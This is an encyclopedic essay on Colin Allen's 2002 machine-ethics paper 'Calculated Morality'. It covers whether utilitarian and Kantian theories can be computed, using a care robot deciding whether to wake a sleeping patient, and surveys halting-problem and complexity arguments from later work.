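# Colin Allen's "Calculated Morality: Ethical Computing in the Limit" (2002)

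## The 2002 paper and the question it asks

"Calculated Morality: Ethical Computing in the Limit" is a conference paper that the philosopher Colin Allen published in 2002. It belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to build computers and robots that can make moral decisions, a field that had hardly any literature at the time. Moral philosophers have developed several general theories of what makes an act right, and some of them read almost like instructions. Under one, you add up the good and harm that each option would cause and choose the option with the best total. Under another, you check whether everyone could act on the principle you are about to act on. In the years around the paper, Allen was working on whether a computer could follow such instructions with limited information, time and ability to predict.

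Allen's CV lists "Calculated Morality" as a conference paper with no co-author. It appeared in volume I of *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making and Human Action*, which Iva Smit and George Lasker edited for the International Institute for Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics (IIAS) in Windsor, Ontario. Allen gave a talk with the same title in August 2002 at the 14th International Conference on Systems Research, Informatics and Cybernetics in Baden-Baden, Germany. The conference ran from 29 July to 3 August, according to Open Library's entry for *Advances in decision technology and intelligent information systems* (2002), another volume of its papers. The next year's volume in the series added artificial intelligence to its title, *Cognitive, emotive and ethical aspects of decision making in humans and in artificial intelligence* (Smit, Wallach and Baker,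 2003). Smit, a consultant with a doctorate in organisational and health psychology, and Wendell Wallach, of Yale's bioethics centre, were writing papers with Allen by 2005.

The text of the 2002 paper does not appear to be available online, so readers have to infer Allen's thinking at the time from earlier and later sources: "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", which Allen wrote with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser in 2000; the later papers with Smit and Wallach; *Moral Machines*, the 2009 book with Wallach; and two interviews in which Allen looked back. These make the paper's subject fairly clear but not the steps of its argument, and it may or may not have included any given argument from the 2000 paper or the book. The title is also ambiguous. In the theory of computation, "in the limit" describes a procedure that may revise its answer a finite number of times before it settles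 on the right one, but the phrase can also simply mean "at the extreme".

### How Allen came to the subject

Allen received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1989 and then taught at Texas A&M University. Allen's publications over the next decade were mostly about animal minds, including work on the feeding decisions of Steller's jays. But Allen had also taken courses in artificial intelligence and written software as a doctoral student, when neural networks were coming back into fashion. The two interests stayed separate for years. In the Carnegie Council's 2022 podcast *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen said they were brought together by a side project that produced a logic textbook and software to help students learn logic. Because of that work, the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* invited Allen to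 write an article on any topic.

In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview that the Austrian defence ministry published, Allen recalled getting the topic from a passing remark. A leading figure in artificial intelligence had listed topics where philosophers could help, including "how to make a machine behave ethically". Allen looked into what philosophers had already written about it and found very little. By 2022 Allen could no longer find the remark or say who had made it, beyond somebody like Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, two of the field's founders.

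"I am not an ethicist!" Allen told the Austrian interviewer. With the computer science courses in mind, Allen began by asking "whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could in fact be computed", where a moral philosopher would usually ask which theory was correct. Jeremy Bentham held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Immanuel Kant held that an act is right only if everyone could act on the principle behind it. Allen brought in Varner, a colleague who worked in ethics, to help with that side of the paper. Zinser, the third author, was a master's student at Texas A&M.

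### The 2000 paper and the moral Turing Test

The title of the 2000 paper borrows from Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*, and Allen has since called it "pretentious". The paper set out to survey the disputes among ethicists, consider whether a "moral Turing Test" could avoid them, and assess the computational difficulties of each approach to building a moral machine. Those difficulties depend on how much a full moral calculation would have to include.

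The disputes are a problem for an engineer because nobody can build to a specification that its authors are still arguing about. Allen later came to think the disputes less damaging than they look. Philosophers gravitate to hard cases because that is where their theories disagree, Allen said in the Austrian interview, and this hides how much people agree on in practice: utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all accept that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train. The point is fair, but it helps less with a machine whose ordinary work consists of small conflicts between one good and another.

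The moral Turing Test was meant to avoid the disagreement. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the interrogator cannot, the machine passes, without anyone having to define intelligence. Allen, Varner and Zinser considered restricting the conversation to morality. If interrogators could not identify the machine more often than chance, it would count as a moral agent by this criterion.

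A machine could do well on a test of that kind by talking well, so they also considered a test of conduct. In the proposal, which Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) quote in *Why Machine Ethics?*, the interrogator reads paired descriptions of actual, morally significant actions by a human and a machine, with every clue to their identity removed. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, and the machine fails if the interrogator reliably does better.

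Interrogators can identify a machine because it behaves too well. Suppose the descriptions come from a hospital ward, and the machine never snaps at a patient or skips a dose at the end of a double shift. Interrogators might identify it nine times in ten, and it would fail because it behaved better than the nurses. The 2000 paper therefore also describes a "comparative" version, in which the interrogator doesn't guess which agent is the machine but says whether one of the two behaved less morally than the other. The machine passes if it is not judged the worse one.

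This is a better test, but its standard depends on the humans who supply the other half of each pair, and humans behave badly fairly often. Allen and colleagues concede that matching humans might be too low a bar for a machine. Other critics doubted that passing would mean much. In *The Problem of Autonomous Moral Agents*, Stahl used the moral Turing Test to argue that existing computers could not grasp the meaning of the information they processed, and so could reflect morality only in the most basic sense. The debate has continued. Bohn defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, Diane Proudfoot contrasted the moral test with Turing's own in 2024, and Bohn published a reply in 2025.

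Whatever its merits, a test of this sort only grades a finished machine. It gives a designer no help with what to put inside.

### A robot, a sleeping patient and two theories

In 2006 Allen, Wallach and Smit noted that companies were putting considerable effort into service robots for the elderly and the homebound. One of these robots might look after a patient whose doctor has prescribed a tablet for ten in the evening. At ten the patient is asleep, after two bad nights. Should the robot wake the patient?

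Under consequentialist theories, an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. A consequentialist robot would compare two outcomes, one in which the patient takes the tablet on time but loses some sleep, and one in which the patient sleeps on and takes it late. Utilitarianism, the best-known of these theories, measures outcomes by the wellbeing of everyone affected, so if the alarm would also wake a daughter in the next room, the robot would include her lost sleep in the total.

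Deontological theories judge acts right or wrong according to duties rather than by comparing possible futures. The relevant facts here might be that the patient asked that morning not to be disturbed, or that the family promised the doctor that no dose would be late. Kant's test is deontological, and the case shows how hard it is to apply. "Wake the sick when their treatment calls for it" looks like a principle everyone could act on, and so does "let the sick sleep when they have asked to". The robot needs some way to settle which principle its act falls under before it can apply the test.

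Duties still appeal to programmers. Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* favours a consequentialist approach but gives the usual advantages of rules: they do not require a deep calculation of outcomes, and a machine that follows them is easier for humans to predict. The single rule "give every dose on time" would settle the case, but a robot that also had the rule "never wake a sleeping patient" could not obey both. Allen and colleagues describe how a designer can then treat the rules as hard constraints, which the machine must never break, or as soft ones, which can give way to other goals but need a further formula for resolving conflicts. If that formula compares the harm each breach would do, the machine must calculate outcomes after all.

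A robot that made this decision by either route would be an artificial moral agent, meaning a machine or program built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do. An alarm clock set for ten o'clock affects the patient just as much, but it isn't an artificial moral agent. The computer that once blocked Allen's credit card wasn't one either. It blocked the card after he drove from Texas to California, because a purchase nearly 2,000 miles from home looked suspicious, and it had no means of considering how its decision would affect him. Allen has compared the word "artificial" here to its use in "artificial sweetener", to warn that the product may not be the same thing as the original. The 2006 paper likewise puts off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and discusses only how to get one to act as if it were.

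The top-down approach is to program the robot with an explicit ethical theory or a set of rules and leave it to apply them. Allen has said that the early question about Kant and Bentham later became the "top down" approach of *Moral Machines*. Its great advantage is that anyone can read the rules and use them to explain why the robot woke the patient. In a bottom-up approach, the machine instead learns or evolves acceptable behaviour, for instance from records of what good nurses did, without anyone stating a theory in advance. A hybrid approach uses explicit principles to check and correct what the machine has learned. So an argument that no machine could compute Bentham's theory or Kant's is an argument against the top-down approach, but not against a robot trained on the nurses' records.

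### Three questions in one

People are still working on the question "Can ethics be computed?" *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, investigates morality "from a computational perspective". When asked about the robot at the bedside, the question divides into three separate questions.

One is whether a procedure exists at all. A problem is computable if some step-by-step procedure always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. Suppose somebody hands the robot a finite list of what might follow from each option, with a probability *p* and a value *v* for every item. Then it can work out an expected value for each option,

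V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

and choose the larger. (Strictly, consequentialism as defined above is about the outcome that actually follows; expected value is the usual stand-in when nobody knows which one will.) Take some invented numbers. Waking the patient costs 2 units of wellbeing for certain, so V = −2. A late dose carries a 10% chance of a crisis that costs 30 units and otherwise does no harm, so letting the patient sleep comes to 0.1 × −30 = −3. The robot should wake the patient. With the list in hand this is arithmetic, and nobody doubts that a procedure exists. That is not true of every well-defined problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

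Even though the procedure exists, it may not finish in time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it does not grow too quickly as the problem gets larger. If the robot looks ahead hour by hour, with two options each hour and two ways the patient might respond, there are four branches an hour and 4²⁴ possible histories after a day, or about 280 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about five hours further ahead in the same time. That is no use to a patient who needs the tablet tonight. But listing every history is the crudest method available, so this count shows that the method is impractical, not necessarily that the problem is intractable.

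It may also be impossible to know the inputs. In the example, the decision depends on the 10% figure. If it were 5%, letting the patient sleep would come to −1.5, which is better than −2, and the robot should leave the patient alone. The right figure has to come from medical trials, the patient's records, sensors, or asking the patient the day before, and no amount of computing power can replace these sources. Some of what matters, such as how the patient will feel about it next week, may not be available from any source. A robot that works by duties has a version of the same difficulty, since it has to know whether this morning's request not to be disturbed was meant to cover medicine.

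The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. In chess, both players can see everything on the board and a procedure for perfect play exists, but working through every possible game would take far too long. The bedside sum can be done instantly, but the result is worthless if the 10% is wrong.

Allen has sometimes kept the questions apart. In the Austrian interview, he says there would not be enough time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. The 2006 paper separates the questions less clearly. It describes key ethical principles as apparently "computationally intractable, putting them beyond the limits of effective computation", because any action has essentially limitless consequences. "Intractable" refers to how long a computation takes, while "effective computation" is the textbook term for whether a procedure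 exists at all. The reason given could support any of three conclusions. If the consequences never end, a procedure that has to add them all up one by one never finishes. If they are merely very numerous, the sum comes out too late. If most of them are unforeseeable, they are left out of the sum, and a faster computer would not correct the error.

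## Why carrying out an ethical theory in full may be impossible

Suppose the robot at the bedside is utilitarian and follows its theory exactly. If it wakes the patient at ten, the patient may be too tired to see a friend who had planned to visit the next day. The friend may drive somewhere else and have an accident, or meet somebody and get married. These events have their own effects, and under standard utilitarianism, effects count no matter how late they occur. A harm to a stranger in fifty years matters as much as an equal harm to the patient tonight. Allen and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they say that any action has essentially limitless consequences, citing the 2000 paper.

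The robot also needs to know about everyone those effects reach. To count the daughter's lost sleep, it has to know that she is in the next room, how lightly she sleeps and whether she has to drive to work in the morning. If a late dose brought on a crisis, a nurse would have to come, and the robot would also have to count the patients that nurse would otherwise have seen. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) points out that a consequentialist calculation takes more time and storage as an act affects more people.

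In the Austrian interview, Allen said it may be "really impossible to gather and process all the information" that a machine needs to make a decision by explicit rules. He called the result a "computational black hole". Even a short rule can create this problem. The first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, written for his stories in the 1940s, forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Taken literally, the clause about inaction makes the robot responsible for every harm it could prevent, anywhere. Wallach (2007) writes in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* that to apply such laws sensibly, a robot would need to know their exceptions, understand human motives, and have some way to manage decisions when its information was inadequate.

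A sensible person would stop calculating at some point, but the theory provides no stopping point. Thinking for another minute is itself an act, which delays the tablet but may reveal a danger the robot had missed. A robot that applied its theory to everything it did would have to work out whether the extra minute was worthwhile, then whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on. A designer can end the regress with a rule such as "look one day ahead and then act". However good the rule is, it comes from the designer and not the theory, so a robot that follows it is no longer carrying out the theory in full.

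### How fast the possible histories multiply

The earlier sum assumed two options and two responses an hour, which is too few for most nights. If the robot has 10 possible acts at each step (wake the patient, dim the light, ring the nurse and so on) and any of 10 events can follow, there are 100 combinations for one step and 100ⁿ possible histories after *n* steps. A computer that evaluates a billion histories a second would need 10 seconds for five steps, about 17 minutes for six, 116 days for eight and about 3,170 years for ten. If each step covers five minutes, the robot can't examine everything that might happen in the next 50 minutes.

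A faster computer hardly helps, because each extra step multiplies the work by 100. In the same time, a machine 1,000 times faster gets only 1.5 steps further (100^1.5 = 1,000), which covers another seven and a half minutes in the patient's case.

Ten events is also too low a figure when other people are involved. Ten people who can each react in one of two ways can react in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so three steps take about 18 minutes instead of a thousandth of a second. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) build a formal framework on this kind of trade-off, between "moral breadth", the range of beings an agent treats as morally relevant, and "moral depth", the reasoning it takes to evaluate how those beings interact. An agent with limited resources can have more of one only by having less of the other.

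Like the earlier sum, these numbers are an objection only to searching through every history. The conclusion of *Moral Machines* is also about speed. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Wallach and Allen as finding top-down theorizing "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", which is a weaker claim than saying no computer could ever do it.

### What a Kantian machine would have to know

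Kant's test seems to avoid this problem because the agent doesn't have to add anything up. It only checks whether everyone could act on its principle, which Kant called a maxim. *Automated Kantian Ethics* favours Kant for machines partly because this kind of test evaluates a single act and needs little data about the world. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) describes how a machine might run Kant's test. On one reading of Kant, a simple consistency check on the maxim is enough to classify an act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers suggests that designers might strengthen the check with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

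The extra rules bring facts about the world back in. One of Kant's examples is borrowing money on a promise you don't intend to keep. "Promise falsely whenever you need money" fails because, if everyone acted on it, lenders would stop believing promises and nobody could borrow that way. The sentence itself contains no contradiction, so a machine needs some model of how lenders behave to reject it.

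The robot at the bedside would have to identify the purpose of its own act and then predict what patients would do if every carer woke the sick whenever their treatment required it. Patients might sleep better, knowing that they would never miss a dose, or they might start lying about which tablets they had taken, which would defeat the practice. The robot must also decide which circumstances belong in the maxim, since two bad nights might make this case different from an ordinary evening. Wallach (2007), in a lecture given in December 2006, treated this as a weakness of top-down theories in general, because they all run into versions of the frame problem, which is roughly the problem of how a machine can limit what it considers without first considering everything. He said that these theories require, among other things, knowledge of human psychology, knowledge of the effects of actions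 in the world, and an ability to judge whether the available information is sufficient.

Still, the Kantian robot has a much smaller task than the utilitarian one. It has to determine whether a general practice would defeat itself, and it can ignore what the friend does with a free afternoon. But it may finish that task without a usable answer. Allen and colleagues complain that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible acts or fail to recommend any, and a consistency check could easily permit either waking the patient or not.

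### Facts that no computer can supply

Even if the utilitarian robot had a computer fast enough to go through all 100ⁿ histories, however large *n* was, it would need a probability for each of them. Wallach expected that online data and chips in everything from cars to trash cans could eventually give machines much richer sources of information than humans have. Such sources would help the robot with facts about this evening, but not about the friend's grandchildren, who don't exist yet.

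The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that humans are in the same position. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman's life on a whim. Sparing her seems clearly good, but if she was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's crimes are among the consequences, and the bandit could not have known that.

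Even quite trivial acts can affect who is born, and acts that do so go on having effects for as long as there are people. If the robot's alarm changes the daughter's next day by a few minutes, she may later conceive a different child from the one she would have had, with different descendants. The effects anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the whole, so on Lenman's view they give us very little reason to think an act is right by consequentialist standards.

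The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. For every chain of events by which waking the patient leads to a future tyrant, there is an equally likely chain by which letting the patient sleep does. Write *N* for the expected value of an act's foreseeable effects and *F* for the expected value of all the others. Then

V(wake) − V(sleep) = [N(wake) − N(sleep)] + [F(wake) − F(sleep)],

and if the robot has no reason to expect better distant effects from one act than from the other, the last bracket is zero. The robot can weigh the lost sleep against the risk of a crisis and ignore everything else. If this works, it removes most of the difficulty, because a calculation with no end shrinks to one that fits on the back of an envelope.

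Lenman objected that the reply relies on a principle of indifference, the rule of assigning equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Philosophers have long disputed that rule, and having no evidence about two chances is different from having evidence that they are equal. The reply also concerns only expected value, so if the right act is the one that actually turns out best, the robot still cannot determine whether it has done the right thing.

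Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defended the cancelling reply for accidental effects such as a change in who is conceived. She found a harder problem in cases where there are real reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. A patient whom the robot wakes every night may settle into a healthy routine, or may resent the robot and switch it off, and either could matter for years. There is no reason to think these outcomes equally likely. A trial of night-time waking might provide figures for the first year or two, but no trial could measure effects a century away.

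The reply that effects cancel out is probably good enough for the friend's free afternoon, but it is much weaker for effects that follow a pattern. Both points apply to a human nurse as much as to a robot, so they are poor evidence against machines in particular. Allen and colleagues raised the general difficulty themselves, asking how an ethical theory can give human beings sufficient guidance if nobody can implement it as a computer program.

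### The halting problem and the drone

Even a machine with all the facts and unlimited time could not have a perfect procedure for following a consequentialism that sets no end date on the consequences it counts. This is because of the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop.

Suppose some procedure, H, could determine whether any program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H returns yes, D runs forever, and if H returns no, D stops. So when D receives its own text, it runs forever if H returns that it will stop, and stops if H returns that it won't. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

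A moral version of this problem involves a button that starts some program P. Pressing it brings a small immediate benefit, but somebody gets a painful shock if P ever stops. A utilitarian robot should press the button if P runs forever and not otherwise. A procedure that gave the right answer for every possible P would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists, even for a robot that has the full text of P. The case is far-fetched, and it requires a computer with unlimited memory and a future that never ends. If only the next hundred years counted, the robot could in principle find the answer by running P for as many steps as fit into that time.

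Kantian machines can face a similar barrier. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of statements in standard first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the set is consistent. A designer can avoid this problem by making the robot state its maxims in a more restricted language, but then the robot can't express some maxims.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to reach a much more ambitious conclusion, that a machine that has learned its moral principles bottom-up is not a full moral agent. The argument doesn't address top-down machines. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must be able to analyse new information and make new decisions in all scenarios, and gives the example of a program that controls a military drone. The program has inferred three moral commitments and is considering a strike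 on a target site when it has to reassess the situation quickly and look for a new action. Nobody can be absolutely certain that this search will end. If it doesn't, the drone continues with its current action without having decided to.

Turing's theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. As Stenseke states it in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), the theorem is about arbitrary programs. People can still prove that a particular program stops, and programmers can write programs for which the proof is easy. For example, a timer could cut off the drone's search after two seconds. The drone would then take the best action it had found or, if it had found none, break off the attack and return to base. Nobody has to solve the halting problem to know that the drone will always end up with an instruction as long as the timer works.

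Passamonti could answer that turning back when the timer runs out isn't a decision either, since the drone didn't reason its way to it. That is a serious complaint about some defaults. A drone that went ahead with the strike whenever its search was slow would kill people just because it had run out of time. But the fault there is in the default, and the designers can choose a better one in advance, much as driving instructors teach learners to brake when they can't make out what is on the road. The deadline doesn't guarantee a good decision, because the drone may stop a moment before it would have found a better option. Humans run out of time too, so a standard that required a fresh, fully reasoned decision in every scenario would also disqualify them.

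Checking whether a given machine is moral is a separate problem. Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, and Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every property of what programs compute. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general. Fox (2024) disagrees in part, finding in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being moral or contained. Checking for these traits is therefore not necessarily impossible, but being certain about a particular machine would still require a formal proof based on precise descriptions of the machine and the trait.

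### Answers that may still change

The title of Allen's paper may refer to computability in the limit, a technical idea that E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each published in 1965. Some problems that no ordinary procedure can solve are computable in this sense. For each problem *x*, the procedure computes a guess *g*(*x*, *t*) after *t* steps. It settles on the correct answer after a finite number of revisions, but it never indicates that it has settled.

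In the button example, the robot starts with the guess "P never stops, so press" and simulates P one step at a time. If P stops in the simulation, the robot switches permanently to "don't press". It changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But if P is still running, even after a million steps, the robot can't tell whether P will stop later, so it can never confirm that "press" is right.

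The phrase "in the limit" doesn't appear in the 2006 paper or the Austrian interview. The difficulties Allen describes there, too much information and too little time, don't depend on the phrase, so neither source shows what it means in the title.

A robot that looked one day ahead, then two, then three might behave in a similar way, changing its verdict on waking the patient several times before settling. It might never settle, since good and bad effects could keep alternating. The tablet is due at ten, so the robot has to act on whatever guess it holds by then. Computability in the limit puts no bound on how many revisions are still to come or on how much harm an early guess might do. To use the guess responsibly, the robot would need an estimate of how likely the guess was to change, and the definition doesn't provide one.

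## Whether limited calculation is enough, and what complexity results show

Nobody can list every consequence of waking a patient, but a utilitarian may reply that this isn't necessary. On this view, utilitarianism is a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right whether or not anyone can check. This differs from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose. In chess, for example, the best move is the one that leads to the best result against perfect play. This definition is sound even though players can't apply it in most positions and rely on rules of thumb instead.

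Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to answer critics who rejected the theory because applying it leads to difficulties and paradoxes. He argued that they confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Peter Railton (1984) described a "sophisticated" consequentialist, who aims at good consequences but doesn't calculate them when calculating would make things worse. For example, someone who worked out the benefit of every kindness to a friend would probably be a worse friend. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups views like Railton's with R. M. Hare's as "indirect utilitarianism". Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

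This is only a partial answer for an engineer, because the robot needs a program and "do whatever turns out best" isn't one. The engineer can, however, choose a rule by its likely results. Suppose, as before, that waking the patient means a loss of 2 units and a crisis means a loss of 30. A late dose carries a 10% risk of a crisis on 80% of nights and a 2% risk on the rest, so letting the patient sleep loses an average of 3 units on a risky night and 0.6 on a safe one. A robot that always judged the risk correctly would lose 1.72 units a night on average. One that always woke the patient would lose 2, which is 0.28 more. But a robot that estimates the risk each night will sometimes be wrong, and each mistake adds an average of 1.08 units to the loss. If it misjudges more than about a quarter of nights, always waking the patient works better.

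It helps that the engineer can make this comparison over months, with trial data, rather than in the last seconds before ten o'clock. But a trial measures only near consequences, so the doubts about distant effects now apply to the choice of rule. Bales's reply defends utilitarianism against the charge that it is false because nobody can carry it out, but it doesn't settle which procedure the engineer should install. Stenseke asks what the point of moral theorizing is if it can't inform decisions in practice, and proposes that a theory meant to guide agents should set them only problems they have the resources to solve.

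### Doing as well as people do

Nurses decide every night whether to wake patients, and they don't consider the patients' grandchildren. If they can act well on so little calculation, perhaps a robot can too. Such a robot can be much better than an alarm clock even if it is a poor utilitarian. Allen and Wallach had a similarly modest goal. In an interview published in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen said they wrote *Moral Machines* to ask how to make the kinds of machines that people were already building morally better.

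In the undergraduate thesis *Ethics in Computing*, Hale (2019) makes a similar case in formal terms, arguing that computable procedures can match the verdicts of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics closely enough for practical use, although an exact match is impossible. One obstacle is that some quantities have no expected value. If the benefit of an act follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the average does not converge as more samples are taken, so the robot has no expected benefit to maximise.

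Some evidence also suggests that people get by on shallow reasoning. When predicting each other in experimental games ("she thinks that I think…"), people go about one and a half levels deep on average, according to a study that Stenseke cites. Limited reasoning can even help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a known number of rounds, perfect reasoners betray each other in the last round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can reach a stable pattern of cooperation.

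However, the fact that a nurse can manage with little calculation is weak evidence that a robot could. The nurse has spent decades among people who get tired, feel pain and make promises, and that experience replaces much of the calculation that would otherwise be needed. Stenseke similarly argues that obeying the law looks computationally simple only because people already share a great deal of understanding, and courts settle the cases that this understanding doesn't cover.

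### Jeremy, a utilitarian program

A narrow task leaves fewer acts and fewer people to consider. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used this in a program called Jeremy, after Bentham, which advises a user on which of several acts is right by utilitarian standards. The method requires three numbers for each person an act would affect: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure on a scale from 2 to −2, how long it would last, and how probable it is. The program multiplies them and adds up the results,

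total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability),

then recommends the act with the highest total. With invented numbers, the bedside case might look like this:

| Act | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Patient | −1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wake | Daughter | −1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Let sleep | Patient | −2 | 5 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Let sleep | Daughter | −1 | 5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

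Waking the patient comes to −1.1 and letting the patient sleep comes to −1.5, so the program would recommend waking. If the effects of a crisis lasted three days instead of five, letting the patient sleep would come to −0.9 and the advice would change.

The arithmetic is trivial, but the user has to supply the twelve numbers and the lists of acts and people, which is the hard part. If the user forgets the patient in the next bed, the program leaves that patient out too. The Andersons treated gathering this information as a separate challenge and pointed out that a human utilitarian would need the same data. They also expected a machine to make fewer arithmetic mistakes and show no favouritism. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites their work as showing that a machine can compute the right act in a way that is "consistent, complete and practical". "Complete" is too strong,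 since the program considers only what the user enters.

The Andersons themselves thought a better theory would also include duties of justice and respect for rights. Their later program MedEthEx dealt with a medical dilemma so narrow that three duties produced only 18 possible cases. A program can examine all 18 almost instantly, so the number of possibilities is no objection in a domain that small.

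### Merging situations that are the same

The robot also has less to calculate because different sequences of events often lead to the same situation. It might dim the light and then ring the nurse, or the other way round. If the patient is in the same condition either way, the robot needs to work out what could happen next only once.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe everything that matters, such as whether the patient is asleep, in pain or alone. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible situations. The robot works backwards. It finds the best act for every situation with one step left, uses those results to find the best act with two steps left, and so on. If Vₖ(s) is the best expected value it can get from situation s with k steps left, and V₀(s) = 0, then

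Vₖ(s) = maxₐ Σₑ p(e) × [r + Vₖ₋₁(s′)],

where p(e) is the probability of event e after act a, r is the immediate good or harm, and s′ is the situation that results.

With 10 acts and 10 events, each situation requires 100 evaluations per step, so 2²⁰ situations over ten steps require 2²⁰ × 100 × 10, or about 1.05 billion, evaluations. A computer that makes a billion evaluations a second would finish in about one second. Listing all 100¹⁰ histories would give the same answer but take that computer about 3,170 years.

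Merging works only if the future depends on the present situation and not on how it came about. But whether an act is right often depends on the past. If the robot promised this morning not to wake the patient, the description of the situation has to include that promise as a feature, and every extra feature doubles the work. With 30 features the calculation takes about 18 minutes. With 60 it takes about 36,500 years, which is longer than listing the histories would take. So merging is a strong reply to the sceptic if the robot has one patient and a few tasks, but a very weak one if the robot must keep track of a whole hospital.

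### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists show that a problem is hard, whatever method a machine uses, by comparing it with other problems. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains those for which a method can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

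For example, suppose the robot has 50 minutes before it must recharge, and five tasks that take 8, 13, 17, 22 and 29 minutes. Each minute of care is worth one unit, and an unfinished task is worth nothing. There are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations of tasks, and the best is 8 + 13 + 29, which fills the time exactly. A robot that always took the longest task that still fitted would choose 29 and then 17, for a total of 46 units.

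Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. It is in NP and is as hard as any other problem in NP. A robot that could always find the best plan quickly could also solve subset sum quickly, by checking whether its best plan used every available minute. Finding the best plan is therefore NP-hard.

NP-hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It rules out a fast method only if P and NP are different, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns the worst case. On this ward, plans that take the same number of minutes can be merged, and since there are only 51 possible totals from 0 to 50, even 60 tasks need about 3,000 steps. The problem gets hard when the times have so many digits that different plans rarely have the same total. Even then, known methods can quickly find a plan within 1% of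 the best, which here would mean losing at most half a minute of care.

### Stenseke's results for three kinds of theory

Stenseke's 2024 analysis in *Artificial Intelligence Review* starts its treatment of consequentialism with the easy case, in which the robot already knows the value of each of n acts and can pick the best in about 3 + 5n steps. When acts interact, as when a sedative and a strong painkiller each help but together do harm, the robot must value whole plans. Four acts make 15 possible plans, or 64 if the order matters. Twenty acts make about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ plans if the order matters, and valuing them all would take 210 years at a billion a second. If an untested plan could have any value, the robot can't safely skip it, even if P equalled NP. But that assumption is extreme, and if a plan can include at most two acts and order doesn't matter, 20 acts make only 210 plans.

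Predicting outcomes is harder still. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them, although a simple chain of causes is easy. The merged calculation above also works only if the robot can observe every feature. If it can't tell whether the patient is in pain, it has to plan around that uncertainty. Over a limited number of steps, this planning problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With no limit on the number of steps, no procedure solves every case. These results support the sceptic, at least about exact calculation.

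Deontology seems to need less computation. A robot with a rule for every situation only has to look up the right one, but somebody must first write all the rules, and the robot must recognise which situation it is in. Stenseke also works through the Golden Rule. Checking 10 acts against 20 of the robot's own preferences takes 200 checks, and checking them against 20 preferences of each of five other people takes 1,000. A computer can do either instantly, but finding out what the five people want is difficult.

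Other versions of deontology are much harder to compute. If the robot looks for rules that nobody would gain by breaking alone and that together produce the greatest total benefit, the problem is NP-hard. Formal logics of obligation range from a deliberately simple one that is tractable to one that is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer every question in it. Stenseke concludes that the common claim that deontology is computationally simpler is often false.

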